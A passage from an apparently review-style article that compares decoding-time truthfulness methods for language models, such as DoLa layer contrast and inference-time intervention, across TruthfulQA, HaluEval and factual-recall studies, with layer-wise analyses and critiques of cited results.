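LLaMA-7B's remaining gain in MC1 appears only with the plausibility constraint switched off. At the usual threshold of 0.1, the model's MC1 is 25.5, against 25.7 without DoLa. MC2 still rises with the constraint on, to 44.1 at 0.1 and 55.6 at the strictest threshold, but MC3 hardly changes at 0.1 and falls at the strictest. The constraint does more harm here than in free writing because people wrote the reference answers and used words that the model would rarely choose. On FACTOR the usual threshold worked, and the correction does not reduce LLaMA-7B's gain there.

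At least one later comparison seems not to use the corrected scoring, which would leave the length bonus in its results. *LayerCake* (2025), a paper on a newer layer-contrast method, lists MC1, MC2 and MC3 scores of 34.2, 64.6 and 32.9 for DoLa on Llama-3-8B. These are closer to the 33.2, 63.4 and 32.1 that Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues got without the softmax than to the 31.7, 48.8 and 23.9 they got with it.

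All ten models in the replication are base models, so it offers no direct evidence about the instruction-tuned models that most people use, although it cites two earlier studies in which DoLa did little or nothing for fine-tuned models. It also leaves out TruthfulQA's written answers, because OpenAI had withdrawn the GPT-3 models needed to judge them. Some baselines also differ within the paper. Qwen2-7B's MC1 score falls from 39 to 37 in the main results but rises from 35.5 to 37.3 in the appendix. The appendix's three baseline scores for that model are identical to its scores for DoLa with the lower half of the layers, so they are probably a copying error and the fall is probably right.

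The same paper contains some evidence on activation steering, though not on steering toward truth. Function vectors are built from the average outputs of selected attention heads while a model reads worked examples of a task, such as words and their antonyms. Adding the vector should let the model do the task without the examples. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues tried this on 36 models. With the standard settings, the vector reached at least 90 percent of the accuracy that five examples in the prompt gave in 20 percent of the combinations of model and task. A long search over layers, heads and strengths raised that share to 52 percent. Instruction-tuned models responded better on average than their base versions, which is evidence against the idea that tuning generally makes a model harder to steer.

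### Six controls and an instruction-tuned model

The best evidence on tuned models comes from Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*. ITI's best-known result started from Alpaca's 32.5 percent on TruthfulQA. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores about 61 percent with ordinary greedy decoding, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct about 76. Sun compared 15 methods and set six controls:

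1. Methods that learn from examples train on 512 questions from HaluEval QA, another hallucination benchmark, and see none from TruthfulQA.
2. Two judge models score the answers, with several wordings of the judging instructions.
3. Every method has to beat free adjustments to ordinary sampling, such as a lower temperature, which makes the choice of words less random.
4. Sun also compares answers of similar length, and answers that are not refusals, so that a change of style does not pass for a gain in truth.
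5. Confidence intervals come from redrawing the set of questions at random 10,000 times.
6. Three runs with different random seeds measure how much scores vary by themselves, which was about 1.3 points either way.

The main comparison used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 100 TruthfulQA questions. Figures are percentages:

| Method | Truthful | Informative | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 66 | 69 | 59 |
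| DoLa, best of seven settings | 65 | 67 | 58 |
| Expert-amateur contrast | 93 | 61 | 57 |
| ITI, best strength | 68 | 65 | 56 |
| Learned adapter | 68 | 72 | 60 |
| Self-critique | 75 | 83 | 71 |

The adapter is a small trained network that adjusts the model's word scores. In self-critique, the model criticises its first answer and then rewrites it. Sampling at a temperature of 0.3 scored 61, higher than everything else in the table except self-critique. With expert-amateur contrast, 93 percent of answers were truthful, but the share that were truthful but uninformative rose from 7 to 36 percent, so the joint score fell slightly.

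One hundred questions are too few to rank the first four rows. On the full set of 817, the judge gave the adapter and greedy decoding different verdicts on 160 questions, about one in five. If DoLa and ITI change verdicts as often, a gap of up to about nine points on 100 questions could be chance. The table therefore can't show that DoLa or ITI does harm, though it makes a gain as large as those reported in 2023 unlikely on this model. On the full set, self-critique's gain shrank from 12 points to 3.1, and the adapter went from one point ahead of greedy decoding to two points behind, so the other rows could change too. Sun reports full-set results for those two methods and low-temperature sampling, but not for DoLa, expert-amateur contrast or ITI.

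The study also may not have tested the two methods at their best. DoLa's official code does not run on Llama 3, so Sun rewrote it. Sun tried seven settings, covering early, middle and late ranges of layers, every fourth layer, and the fixed layers 8, 16 and 24. They scored between 58 and 60, against about 61 for greedy decoding. (The table differs slightly, with 58 for the best setting and 59 for greedy decoding.) A bug could explain one bad setting more easily than seven that all score within three points of greedy decoding, but code that barely changed the model's predictions would also produce such scores. For ITI, Sun tried strengths of 0.5, 1 and 5, whereas Li and colleagues settled on 15. If the units are the same, ITI ran at no more than a third of its original strength. The first control also makes the test stricter for ITI, since its directions presumably had to come from another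 benchmark, whereas in 2023 they came from other TruthfulQA questions.

Sun's own evidence on contamination, meaning overlap between training and test questions, is contradictory. The text reports that training the adapter on TruthfulQA data, with 27 percent overlap, produced a gain of 7.5 points, which fell to one point with outside data. A second experiment varied the overlap in steps:

| Training data for the adapter | Overlap with test | Change in joint score |
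|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, 512 examples | 0% | +1.5 |
| Same domain as TruthfulQA, 100 examples | 0% | +1.0 |
| TruthfulQA, 40 examples | 5% | 0 |
| TruthfulQA, 220 examples | 27% | −1.5 |

In the second experiment, the same degree of overlap lowers the score. Sun interprets the decline as another sign of contamination, but memorised test questions should raise a score, as they did in the first experiment. All the changes in the second experiment are also close to the noise Sun measured. Overlap is a real risk for any method that learns from TruthfulQA, but this study does not show how large that risk is.

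The evidence on judges is more convincing. For the same greedy answers, Llama-3.3-70B gave a joint score of 59 with its default instructions and 83 with a scoring rubric, and Qwen-235B gave 70. Under these three judges, in the same order, the adapter scored one point above greedy decoding, three below and 21 below. The choice of judge shifted the comparison by up to 22 points, which is more than any gap between DoLa, ITI and greedy decoding in the main table. It is therefore also hard to compare a joint score from 2023, which an OpenAI judge produced, with one from 2026.

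Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before answering, did better than any change to the model's internals. It raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 61 to 73 percent on 200 TruthfulQA questions. A version that told the model to think briefly and answer in one or two sentences reached 75 percent with answers less than half as long as those from greedy decoding, so longer answers don't explain the gain. Answering first and then explaining scored 59.5 percent, so the reasoning had to come before the answer. This is consistent with Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning recovers many stored facts.

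The 12-point gain may still be an overestimate. Self-critique gained 12.5 points on the same number of questions but only 3.1 on the full set. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, chain-of-thought prompting lowered the TruthfulQA score by 0.6 points. The evidence for chain-of-thought prompting is stronger on the other benchmarks, where it raised scores by 19.4 points for Llama and 29.5 for Qwen on HaluEval QA, and by 5.6 and 16.0 on TriviaQA.

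### Errors the model is sure about

Instruction tuning may also make some false answers harder to change. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked five base models and their instruction-tuned versions 22,267 factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, many about obscure subjects. They called an error confident if the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's words was at least 0.95. The base models each made between 38 and 104 such errors, and the tuned versions between 560 and 2,061.

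DoLa's plausibility constraint would leave many of these errors uncorrected. It excludes any word with less than a tenth of the top word's probability. If the top word's probability is above 10/11, or about 91 percent, all the other words combined fall below that threshold, so DoLa keeps the top word.

Huang and colleagues tested a simpler form of layer contrast without that constraint. They subtracted the scores of one fixed layer's early readout, multiplied by a strength α, from the final scores. They tried 24 combinations of layer, strength and scaling on 200 confident errors and 200 confident correct answers, and accepted a setting only if it kept at least 97 percent of the correct answers. The net gain is the number of errors fixed minus the number of correct answers lost. Some of the settings:

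| Model and layer | α | Scaling | Errors fixed | Correct answers kept | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, layer 31 of 32 | 0.2 | raw | 0% | 99% | −2 |
| Mistral-7B, layer 20 | 0.5 | normalised | 11% | 92% | +6 |
| Qwen-8B, layer 24 of 36 | 0.2 | raw | 2% | 100% | +4 |
| Qwen-8B, layer 34 | 0.5 | normalised | 4% | 55.5% | −81 |
| Qwen-8B, layer 35 | 0.2 | raw | 1% | 1% | −196 |

The best acceptable settings gained a net two to four answers. Layer 20 of Mistral-7B did better but broke the 97 percent rule. The rule is reasonable because tuned Mistral-7B gave 4,133 confident correct answers and 1,366 confident wrong ones in the full set of questions. At the rates in the table, the layer 20 setting would fix about 150 errors and spoil about 330 correct answers. The last row probably reflects a technical problem, since subtracting a fifth of the previous layer's scores should not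 ruin 99 percent of correct answers unless those scores are on a very different scale.

The paper's explanation is that the wrong word is simply too far ahead. In Mistral-7B's confident errors, it led the true answer's first word by 9.8 points on average. After the subtraction, the lead is:

new lead = final lead − α × lead in the early readout

With α = 0.2, the early readout would have to favour the wrong word by 49 points for the two words to score equally. DoLa gives the early prediction full weight, so a gap of about ten points would be enough, but the plausibility constraint would usually exclude the correct word anyway. The paper's formal proof assumes that the model never stored the fact. No re-ranking method can help in that case, so the proof adds little to the case against contrastive decoding in particular.

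A second test compared layer contrast with rerunning ordinary greedy decoding on four tuned models, using equal numbers of confident errors and confident correct answers. It read out the third-to-last layer, again with α = 0.2. An error also counted as removed if the model declined to answer.

| Model | Errors removed, greedy rerun | Errors removed, layer contrast | Net gain, greedy rerun | Net gain, layer contrast |
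|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 3.7% | 6.2% | +21 | +34 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.7% | +3 | −83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 3.4% | +17 | +14 |
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 0.5% | 2.2% | −3 | +2 |

Greedy decoding should reproduce the same errors every time, so the rerun must have differed in some detail, such as the prompt or the length limit. This matters for the paper's most favourable figure, an 8.3 percent cut in confident errors for LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, because that figure is compared with a baseline of exactly zero. Even so, it was the best result among five remedies on that model, ahead of cautious prompting, self-correction, majority voting over ten samples and an entropy threshold.

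Confident errors are the hardest to fix, but they made up only about 5 to 16 percent of the tuned models' errors on the 22,267 questions. Contrastive decoding has a far better chance of changing the answer when a model gives 40 percent probability to a wrong word and 35 percent to the right one, and this study did not test such cases. It did not test activation steering either, although its probes still separated confident correct answers from confident wrong ones fairly well in the middle layers. ITI is designed to use this kind of signal.

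### What defenders can reply

The methods did improve the first base models, though by less than reported. After the correction, LLaMA-7B still improves on MC1, MC2 and FACTOR. ITI's 2023 gains were measured on written answers, which the missing softmax cannot affect, and steering along a random direction did not reproduce them. Sun accepts that the methods work on base models and claims only that they add little to tuned ones.

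Defenders also argue that the three studies test too little. Their only test of ITI on an instruction-tuned model is Sun's, which used 100 questions and strengths well below the original. ITI did a little better elsewhere, gaining a few points on tuned models in Feng and colleagues' tests of commonsense and arithmetic. There is also some support for newer forms of layer contrast. Sakai and colleagues report that two of their attention rules consistently beat the unmodified Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.2-3B on TruthfulQA. On Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, their Attention-Entropy-Min rule reached an MC3 of 34.8, against 30.3 for DoLa. These multiple-choice gains need the constant test before they count as evidence of better factuality.

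Results on nearly identical models also conflict. Yu and colleagues found that DoLa raised the joint score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 15 points, while Sun found no gain on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. But Sun's baseline score was more than 20 points higher than Yu's, so the two studies must have prompted or judged the models very differently. Some of the 15-point gain may come from correcting errors that a better prompt would have prevented.

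Defenders can also say that a model that scores 61 percent on TruthfulQA has less room to improve than one that scores 30, so the same method will look weaker. This argument is plausible for DoLa. DoLa gained 12 points on LLaMA-7B, from a baseline that Sun puts at about 25 percent, which removed roughly a sixth of the model's failures. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fails on 39 percent of questions, so removing a sixth of its failures would add six or seven points, which a 100-question test could easily fail to detect. The argument is less plausible for ITI, which removed nearly half of Alpaca's failures. Removing half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's failures would add about 19 points, which Sun's test should have detected. Either Sun's version of ITI was too weak, or ITI does not correct the kind of errors that remain after instruction tuning.

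The argument also applies mainly to TruthfulQA. Tuned models still have much room to improve on factual recall. In Huang and colleagues' tests they were less accurate than their base versions, perhaps partly because the base models were shown examples first. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 41.6 percent and its base model 52.3. If layer contrast brought out stored facts, it should help most on recall questions, but DoLa added only 0.3 points on Natural Questions in Yu and colleagues' test.

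## At which layers factual information appears

DoLa may help so little with plain recall because facts do not emerge between the layers it contrasts. Neither family strictly needs later layers to carry more factual information than earlier ones, though descriptions of both often start from that idea. Layer contrast needs the correct word to gain more than the false one between the layer it subtracts and the last layer. Activation steering needs a layer, at any depth, whose activations separate true answers from false ones, and it needs the later layers to turn a shift there into a different word. A model can therefore meet the requirements for steering but not the one for layer contrast.

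### What each method needs from the layers

In layer contrast, a word's gain is the ratio of its final probability to its early one. Here are three invented cases:

| Case | True word, early → final | False word, early → final | Ratios, true and false | Ordinary choice | Choice after contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False word probable from the start | 0.05 → 0.40 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 8 and 1 | false | true |
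| True word ahead throughout | 0.05 → 0.50 | 0.02 → 0.30 | 10 and 15 | true | false |
| Both words start level | 0.01 → 0.30 | 0.01 → 0.50 | 30 and 50 | false | false |

Layer contrast works when the false word is probable from the start, as "Seattle" was in the Washington example, but it does harm when the true word is ahead throughout. Suppose the late layers raise the true word's probability from 0.05 to 0.50 and the false word's from 0.02 to 0.30. The true word gains more percentage points, but contrast compares ratios, and the false word has grown 15-fold while the true word has grown tenfold. After rescaling, the false word has 60 percent of the probability. The plausibility constraint does not prevent this, because it removes only words with less than a tenth of the top word's probability, and 0.30 is far more than a tenth of 0.50. SLED's smaller correction would prevent it. If its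 estimate were the same 60–40 split, the true word would stay ahead at any step size α below about 1.1.

Contrastive decoding can change the order of two words only if the early layer's readout gives one of them a higher probability. If the readout gives both the same probability, as a uniform readout does, contrastive decoding ranks them in the same order as ordinary decoding.

Steering can work at layers where the early readout shows nothing, and most of the heads that ITI shifts are in the early and middle layers. But it needs later layers to process the shift. A fixed vector added at the very end of the network changes each word's score by nearly the same amount on every question, so a vector that makes "Olympia" more probable in a question about Washington would also do so in questions about France. One vector can help with both only if later layers combine it with what the activations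 already contain about the question.

### True and false words that rise together

Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues used TruthfulQA to test the assumption behind layer contrast. At every layer, they read out the probability of the correct answer, an incorrect answer and the highest-ranked word. The probabilities of both answers stayed near zero for much of the network, then began to rise at the same layer. The researchers argue that subtracting a layer from before the rise does little to help the decoder identify the correct answer.

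The plots behind this argument run from 0 to 1, so probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0001 look the same. Layer contrast divides a word's final probability by its starting one, so if both words ended at 0.4, it would favour the word that started at 0.0001 by a factor of ten. Two words that appear to start level on the plots may therefore gain very different amounts. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues describe the same pattern in LLaMA-7B and Pythia, the two models that DoLa still improved on TruthfulQA, so the pattern can't by itself explain why DoLa fails on the others.

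They also looked for a cause of the sudden late rise. The second, gentler stage of pretraining that many recent models go through did not explain it. OLMo-7B, whose developers publish intermediate versions, already showed the rise after 100 billion word pieces of text, long before its first stage ended at 2.7 trillion. Differences in architecture, such as the number of layers or the vocabulary size, did not explain it either.

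Unlike the other models' readouts, Gemma-2-9B's gave the top word a probability of nearly 1 in the early layers. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues point out that Google trained this model partly to imitate a larger one. A simpler explanation may be that its lowest readouts mostly repeat the latest word, as MPT-7B's do.

Huang and colleagues measured the top word's lead over the second-ranked word in answers that the model gave with at least 95 percent confidence. In Mistral-7B, the lead stayed at or below 0.3 points up to layer 26 of 32 and then passed 4 points within three layers. In the instruction-tuned version, the word the model finally chose moved into first place and stayed there from layer 28.4 on average when the answer was wrong and from layer 27.3 when it was right. In tuned Qwen3-8B, the average was layer 35.3 of 36 for both wrong and right answers.

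In roughly the last 15 percent of the layers, true and false answers thus have the same large lead over the runner-up. This is partly a result of the selection, since every answer that ends with 95 percent confidence must have a large lead by then. The lead also doesn't show whether the true word was gaining on the false one, because the runner-up is often some other word.

Their test of subtraction comes closer to answering that question. For confident errors, they recorded the typical rank of the true word in the vocabulary before and after subtracting an early readout. If the true word had gained more than its rivals in the late layers, subtraction would have moved it up, but none of the eight settings in their table did so. In Mistral-7B, its typical rank went from 16 to between 16 and 23, depending on the setting. In Qwen3-8B, it went from 7 to between 7.5 and 11, except in one setting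 where it dropped to 4,533. A typical rank can hide individual successes, and one of these settings corrected 11 percent of the errors. On the whole, though, when the models are confidently wrong, the true word does not seem to gain more than its rivals in the late layers, as layer contrast requires.

Subtraction is also less likely to recover obscure facts, because the correct word is less often among the top candidates. In confident errors on TriviaQA, whose subjects are fairly well known, the correct word ranked in the top five in 46 percent of cases for Mistral-7B and 56 percent for Qwen3-8B. On PopQA, whose subjects are rarer, the figures were 21 and 28 percent. A method that demotes the top word may also promote one that is useless as an answer. Among the candidates ranked second to fifth, 27 percent in Mistral-7B were punctuation or fragments of words, and 39 percent in Qwen3-8B were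 single characters.

### Factual words that depend on the middle layers

An early readout shows when a word becomes visible, which may be long after the model has done the work of finding it. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, looked for the layers that do this work. They switched off the feed-forward networks in a run of neighbouring layers by setting their outputs to zero, and measured how much probability the answer lost:

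signal(w) = log p_full(w) − log p_switched-off(w)

A word whose probability drops from 0.40 to 0.02 has a signal of 3.0, and a word that doesn't depend on those layers has a signal near zero. Ryu and colleagues repeated the test with the window at different depths. The answer depended most on layers 12 to 18 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 20 to 26 in Mistral-7B-Instruct and 12 to 18 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, although the effect was more spread out in Qwen. The signal was high for names, numbers and answers and close to zero for function words.

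This fits older experiments that traced factual recall to feed-forward networks in the middle layers, and fits less well with the idea that factual information appears only near the end. However, zeroing several layers at once gives the remaining layers activations that did not occur in training, so some of the lost probability may come from general disruption.

Ryu and colleagues also found that hallucinated words had unusually high signals more often than correct ones. The layers that supply true names therefore also supply invented ones, so a word's strong dependence on them does not indicate that it is correct. The signal equals the contrastive score when the weakened model is the amateur, so a contrastive decoder of this kind could favour an invented name over the true one.

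DESCAPE, the decoding method that Ryu and colleagues propose, lowers a word's score when its signal passes a threshold and gives a bonus to words with moderate signals. PruneCD, which skips a few whole layers to make its amateur, uses almost the same signal but rewards high values. Both papers report gains. Both results may hold, since PruneCD selects its layers by their effect on TruthfulQA, while Ryu and colleagues select theirs by the probability of the answer. Still, the disagreement makes it harder to claim that contrast isolates factual knowledge.

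Ryu and colleagues found that feed-forward networks mattered more than attention for factual words, whereas ITI shifts attention heads. The two are compatible because shifting activations in one component can work even if the model retrieves the fact in another.

### Why a probe can read what an early readout cannot

Three measurements on versions of Mistral-7B place factual information at three different depths. The probe and readout results come from Huang and colleagues, and the switching-off test comes from Ryu and colleagues.

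| Measurement | What it detects | Result by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | whether a confident answer is right or wrong | 73–74% at layer 8, 75–78% at 16, 78–81% at 24, 80–82% at 31 |
| Switching off feed-forward networks | which layers the factual word depends on | strongest at layers 20 to 26 |
| Early readout | lead of the top word over the second | 0.3 points or less up to layer 26, above 4 soon after |

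(The probe's figures give the chance that it scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, which would be 50 percent by guessing. They cover three versions of the model.)

These results conflict only if all three measure the same thing. The output step was trained to work with the last layer's activations. When it is applied to an earlier layer, the readout misses any information that doesn't align with one of its word vectors. A probe learns separate weights for each layer, so it can pick up information in any direction of the activation space.

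Suppose an activation in a middle layer has three numbers, (2.0, 2.4, 0.3). The output step scores "Olympia" by the first number and "Seattle" by the second, so the readout at this layer gives 2.0 and 2.4 and ignores the third number. But the third number tends to be higher when the model has found the capital than when it has only found a famous city, so a probe can use it to predict whether the answer will be right. If a later layer adds the third number to the score of "Olympia", the final scores are 2.3 and 2.4, and "Seattle" is still higher. Steering that raises the third number from 0.3 to 0.5 would put "Olympia" ahead. If no later layer used the third number, the probe would work just as well, but steering that number would not change the answer.

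In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the readout at layer 16, which DoLa often used as its amateur, was almost uniform. Yet Ryu and colleagues found that factual words depend most on a span of layers that includes this one. The model seems to be partway through assembling the fact at layer 16, even though the readout there shows almost nothing.

The same distinction applies to the two claims in *The Alignment Paradox*. Huang and colleagues conclude that a confident hallucination gives no early warning, because the readout curves for right and wrong answers overlap. But their probes told the two apart fairly well by layer 8. They also take the probe results as support for the view that the middle layers do not contain the correct name in a hidden form. The probes did not test this, since a probe can detect a wrong answer without identifying the right one.

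It is also unclear what the probes detected. Confident errors were concentrated among questions about obscure subjects, so a probe could do fairly well by measuring how familiar the subject is to the model. A model could usefully decline questions about unfamiliar subjects, but shifting its activations in the direction of familiarity wouldn't supply a missing name. This may be why steered models sometimes become more cautious instead of more accurate. ITI's own probes have an even easier task because they read the last word of a finished answer, whereas an early readout has to find the answer before the model has written it.

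### Right answers that lead early and then lose

The sceptics' results suggest that true and false words become probable together. In some errors, however, the true answer leads through most of the layers and loses near the end. *TRACE* (Ranade, 2026) cites two 2024 studies, by Che Jiang and colleagues and by Lei Yu and colleagues, as evidence that models sometimes suppress a true answer that had support inside the network, and sometimes leave several answers competing until the late layers.

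Layer contrast makes the first of these errors worse. If the true word's probability falls from 0.60 in the earlier layer to 0.30 in the later one, while the false word's rises from 0.10 to 0.50, the later-to-earlier ratios are 0.5 and 5. After normalization, the false word has 91 percent of the probability. Correcting this error would mean favoring the earlier layer, which is the reverse of what DoLa does.

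Ranade reports that in Qwen3-14B, the true answer to one TruthfulQA question led at every layer except the last, which switched to "21 years old". All 15 models in the study wrongly answered another question, about the personality of people born in the Year of the Snake. The true reference answer is that zodiac signs have nothing to do with personality. In Ranade's plots, this answer gained support at some depth in every model before the model chose a stereotype, though in Gemma-3-4B the support was always weak. The layer that best separated it from the other answers ranged from 3 in LLaMA-13B to 31 in Qwen3-30B.

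A lead for the true answer at layer 3 is hard to interpret as knowledge. Ranade scores each answer by the average log probability of its words, and the true answer here is a full sentence, while the false ones are mostly single adjectives. Later words in a sentence are often easy to guess from the words before them, which can raise the average even at a layer where the model has barely processed the question.

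Because the errors have different histories, Ranade argues that no single correction can fix them all. TRACE takes a list of candidate answers, scores each one at every layer, and uses the pattern to choose one of three corrections. It begins by measuring whether the scores change across layers in one way or several. With two candidates, only the gap between them can change, so the pattern always has one dimension. With three, a layer might rank them A, B, C and a later one C, A, B, which no single scaling can produce. The measure is:

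effective dimension = (sum of λ)² / (sum of λ²)

Each λ is the amount of variation in one independent direction. If all the variation is in one direction, the result is 1. If two directions have variation of 9 and 1, the result is 100/82, or about 1.2. TRACE treats any result above 1.0015 as variation in several directions, and about 95 percent of TruthfulQA questions exceed that threshold.

| Correction | When TRACE uses it | What it does | Mean MC1 gain if removed |
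|---|---|---|---|
| Clearest layer | Scores change in several ways | Takes the ranking from the layer that separates the top answer most clearly | 10.15 |
| Signed mixing | One dimension, nine of the 15 models | Moves toward or away from a blend of several layers | 4.54 |
| Earliest state | One dimension, the other six models | Replaces an unconfident final ranking with that of layer 0 | 9.82 |

The mean gain with all three is 12.26 points. Each model gets either signed mixing or the earliest state, depending on a ratio computed once from its weights.

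TRACE applies the clearest-layer correction only if it would change the answer, the final layer is uncertain, and some layer in the upper half of the network has a gap between its top two answers at least 2.7 times as wide as the final layer's. It applies signed mixing only if the blend has a wider gap between its top two answers than the final layer does. If the blend gives the model's current top answer a higher score than the final layer does, TRACE uses the blend. Otherwise it uses twice the final score minus the blend, which is ordinary contrastive decoding with s = 1. For example, if the final scores of answers A and B are −1.0 and −1.2 and the blend gives −1.5 and −2.5, the new scores are −0.5 and 0.1. B now scores higher because its score rose more between the blend and the final layer.

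Ranade tested TRACE with one fixed setting on 15 models and three benchmarks, and it improved MC1 in all 45 combinations. Applying the clearest-layer correction to every question instead lowered the average by 3.08 points and made 25 combinations worse. Using signed mixing for every one-dimensional question in every model made eight combinations worse. If these results hold, they are evidence against any method that always contrasts in one direction.

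TRACE's average gains are weaker evidence about facts than they appear. They were 6.7 points on TruthfulQA, 13.1 on HaluEval-QA and 17.0 on HaluEval-Sum. In the two HaluEval tests, the model chooses between a true and a hallucinated answer or summary. Three Gemma models account for two fifths of the total gain. On the summaries, 13 of the 15 unmodified models chose the true one less than half of the time. For nine of those 13, reversing every choice would have scored higher than TRACE. Such gains can come from undoing a preference for a certain style of summary.

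The earliest-state correction is even more doubtful. Layer 0 encodes only the latest word, so a score from this layer depends on how each word in the answer follows the word before it. The first word's score depends on whatever ends the prompt, probably the same punctuation mark every time. The score therefore doesn't reflect which question the model is answering. Yet this is the only correction the six models received on the two HaluEval tests, where they gained nine points on average. Something in the wording of the answers must distinguish the true ones from the false ones, as in TruthfulQA, where a decision tree could pick the answers without seeing the question.

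The clearest-layer correction is better evidence because it produces nearly all of the TruthfulQA gain. It changed the model's answer on 37 percent of the questions, for a net improvement of about six correct answers per hundred questions, or about one for every six answers changed. Models sometimes abandon a correct early answer, but an early lead is only weak evidence that an answer is correct.

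One of Ranade's illustrations is a question about whether a gin and tonic and a Paloma are both based on tequila. The paper counts "yes" as the true answer, which the model drops in its final layers. But a gin and tonic is made with gin, so either the paper misstates the question or the final layers were right.

TRACE has a single author, and no other group appears to have reproduced it. It also only chooses among answers that the tester supplies. When a model writes freely, it has no such list, so the decoder would have no way to select the two or three answers to follow through the layers.

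### The experiment that would decide

None of these studies measured how much the true word gains relative to the model's own false answer and then tested whether that predicts an intervention's effect. Queiroz Da Silva and colleagues recorded where the words start to rise, Huang and colleagues measured how far the top word leads the second, Ryu and colleagues examined which layers a word depends on, and Ranade examined the ranking of complete answers.

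A decisive test would use one recent instruction-tuned model and two equally large sets of questions. The model would answer one set correctly and the other wrongly, even though repeated questioning shows that it has stored the facts needed for the second set. For each question, researchers would measure at every layer how far the true word scores above the highest-scoring false word. They would need to fit a separate readout to each layer, so that a nearly uniform readout could not hide a difference between the two sets.

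Layer contrast should fix an error when the false word's lead over the true word shrinks between the subtracted layer and the last one, and spoil a correct answer when the true word's lead shrinks. If there are about as many fixable errors as spoiled answers at every depth, no rule for choosing the layer can produce a gain. If fixable errors clearly outnumber spoiled answers at some depth but DoLa still fails there, the problem is how it reads out that layer's predictions, and a better amateur could help.

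For steering, the researchers would fit the difference of means on one topic and apply it to another, at each layer in turn, with random shifts of equal size for comparison. They would measure the change in the true word's final lead. If a probe detects truth well at layer 14 but the shift there moves the lead no more than a random one does, the later layers are not using what the probe detects. If the shift moves the lead only on questions whose facts the model has stored, it is helping recall. If it instead makes "I don't know" more probable on every question, it is making the model more cautious, which the same measurements would show.

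## Results when the methods are tested on the same model

Without such an experiment, the best evidence on whether layer contrast or steering works better comes from the few papers that test both on the same model and questions. Most of these papers use DoLa and ITI as baselines for a new method, and researchers have less reason to tune a baseline carefully than their own method.

### LLaMA-7B in 2023

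Chuang and colleagues published the first comparison of this kind, on TruthfulQA. Figures are percentages:

| LLaMA-7B | MC1 | Truthful | Informative | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain decoding | 25.6 | 30.4 | 96.3 | 26.9 |
| ITI | 25.9 | 49.1 | not given | 43.5 |
| DoLa | 32.2 | 42.1 | 98.3 | 40.8 |

DoLa leads by six points on MC1, and ITI leads by almost three on the joint score. The order probably reverses because MC1 measures how the model rates reference answers that people wrote in advance, while the joint score measures answers the model writes itself. ITI adds the same vector whether the model is reading a true answer or a false one, so much of its effect may cancel out when the answers are ranked. DoLa rescores each word of a reference answer and can reorder the answers directly. ITI's effect doesn't cancel out this way in free writing, because changing the first word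 can change the rest of the answer.

ITI derives its directions from TruthfulQA's labelled answers, while DoLa used the benchmark only to choose between two ranges of layers. Chuang and colleagues therefore describe DoLa as reaching ITI's level without supervised training.

The ITI and DoLa scores in the table are not fully comparable. Chuang and colleagues probably copied the ITI row, since most of its cells are blank and its joint score is the same 43.5 that Li and colleagues reported for ITI with labels from 5 percent of the questions. Li and colleagues started from a higher baseline, 30.5, and multiplied the truthful and informative rates, whereas Chuang and colleagues counted answers that were both truthful and informative. Multiplying Chuang and colleagues' rates gives 29.3 for plain decoding and 41.4 for DoLa, a gain of 12.1 points. ITI gains 13.0 points over its own baseline, so the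 two methods are nearly tied.

DoLa's lead on MC1 also shrinks, from 6.3 points to 3.4, when ITI uses labels from half of the questions. With those labels, ITI scored 28.8 in Li and colleagues' tests. DoLa still improved MC1 on this model after the correction for the missing softmax.

### A smaller model as the amateur

Chuang and colleagues give no ITI results for the larger LLaMA models. They did test expert-amateur contrast on them, with LLaMA-7B as the amateur:

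| Expert | MC1, plain | MC1, 7B amateur | MC1, DoLa | Joint, plain | Joint, 7B amateur | Joint, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 28.3 | 24.4 | 28.9 | 32.4 | 44.4 | 44.6 |
| LLaMA-33B | 31.7 | 33.0 | 30.5 | 31.7 | 36.7 | 49.1 |
| LLaMA-65B | 30.8 | 29.3 | 31.1 | 34.8 | 43.4 | 49.2 |

On the joint score, contrastive decoding with a smaller amateur model matched DoLa on the 13B model and scored 12 and 6 points lower on the other two. It scored higher than DoLa on truthfulness alone in all three comparisons (81.5 percent against 56.4 on the 33B model), but many of its truthful answers were refusals.

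On LLaMA-13B, 33B and 65B, DoLa changed MC1 by +0.6, −1.2 and +0.3 points, so the gain that put it ahead of ITI on LLaMA-7B did not appear in the larger models. Chuang and colleagues attribute the loss on the 33B model to MC1 being a winner-takes-all score that fluctuates more than MC2 and MC3. That may be right, but it also makes the 7B gain weaker evidence, because that gain was measured with MC1 too.

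### Nine comparisons on chat models

Two later papers ran DoLa and ITI side by side on instruction-tuned models. *In-Context Sharpness as Alerts* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared them with Activation Decoding, a method that adjusts the probabilities of candidate next words and, despite its name, does not steer activations. It takes an early readout at each word of the prompt and measures how strongly that readout predicts a candidate. The candidate's probability stays high if a few prompt words predict it strongly, and the decoder lowers it if the support is spread evenly over the prompt.

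*TruthFlow* compares its own steering method with both on 409 TruthfulQA questions that it kept out of training, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the unmodified model's score and the change in points under each method:

| Chat model | Tested in | Joint score | DoLa | ITI | MC1 | DoLa | ITI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Chen and colleagues | 55.8 | +2.7 | −3.3 | 33.5 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
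| Llama-2-13B | Chen and colleagues | 57.5 | +2.5 | +0.3 | 35.3 | −1.0 | +0.1 |
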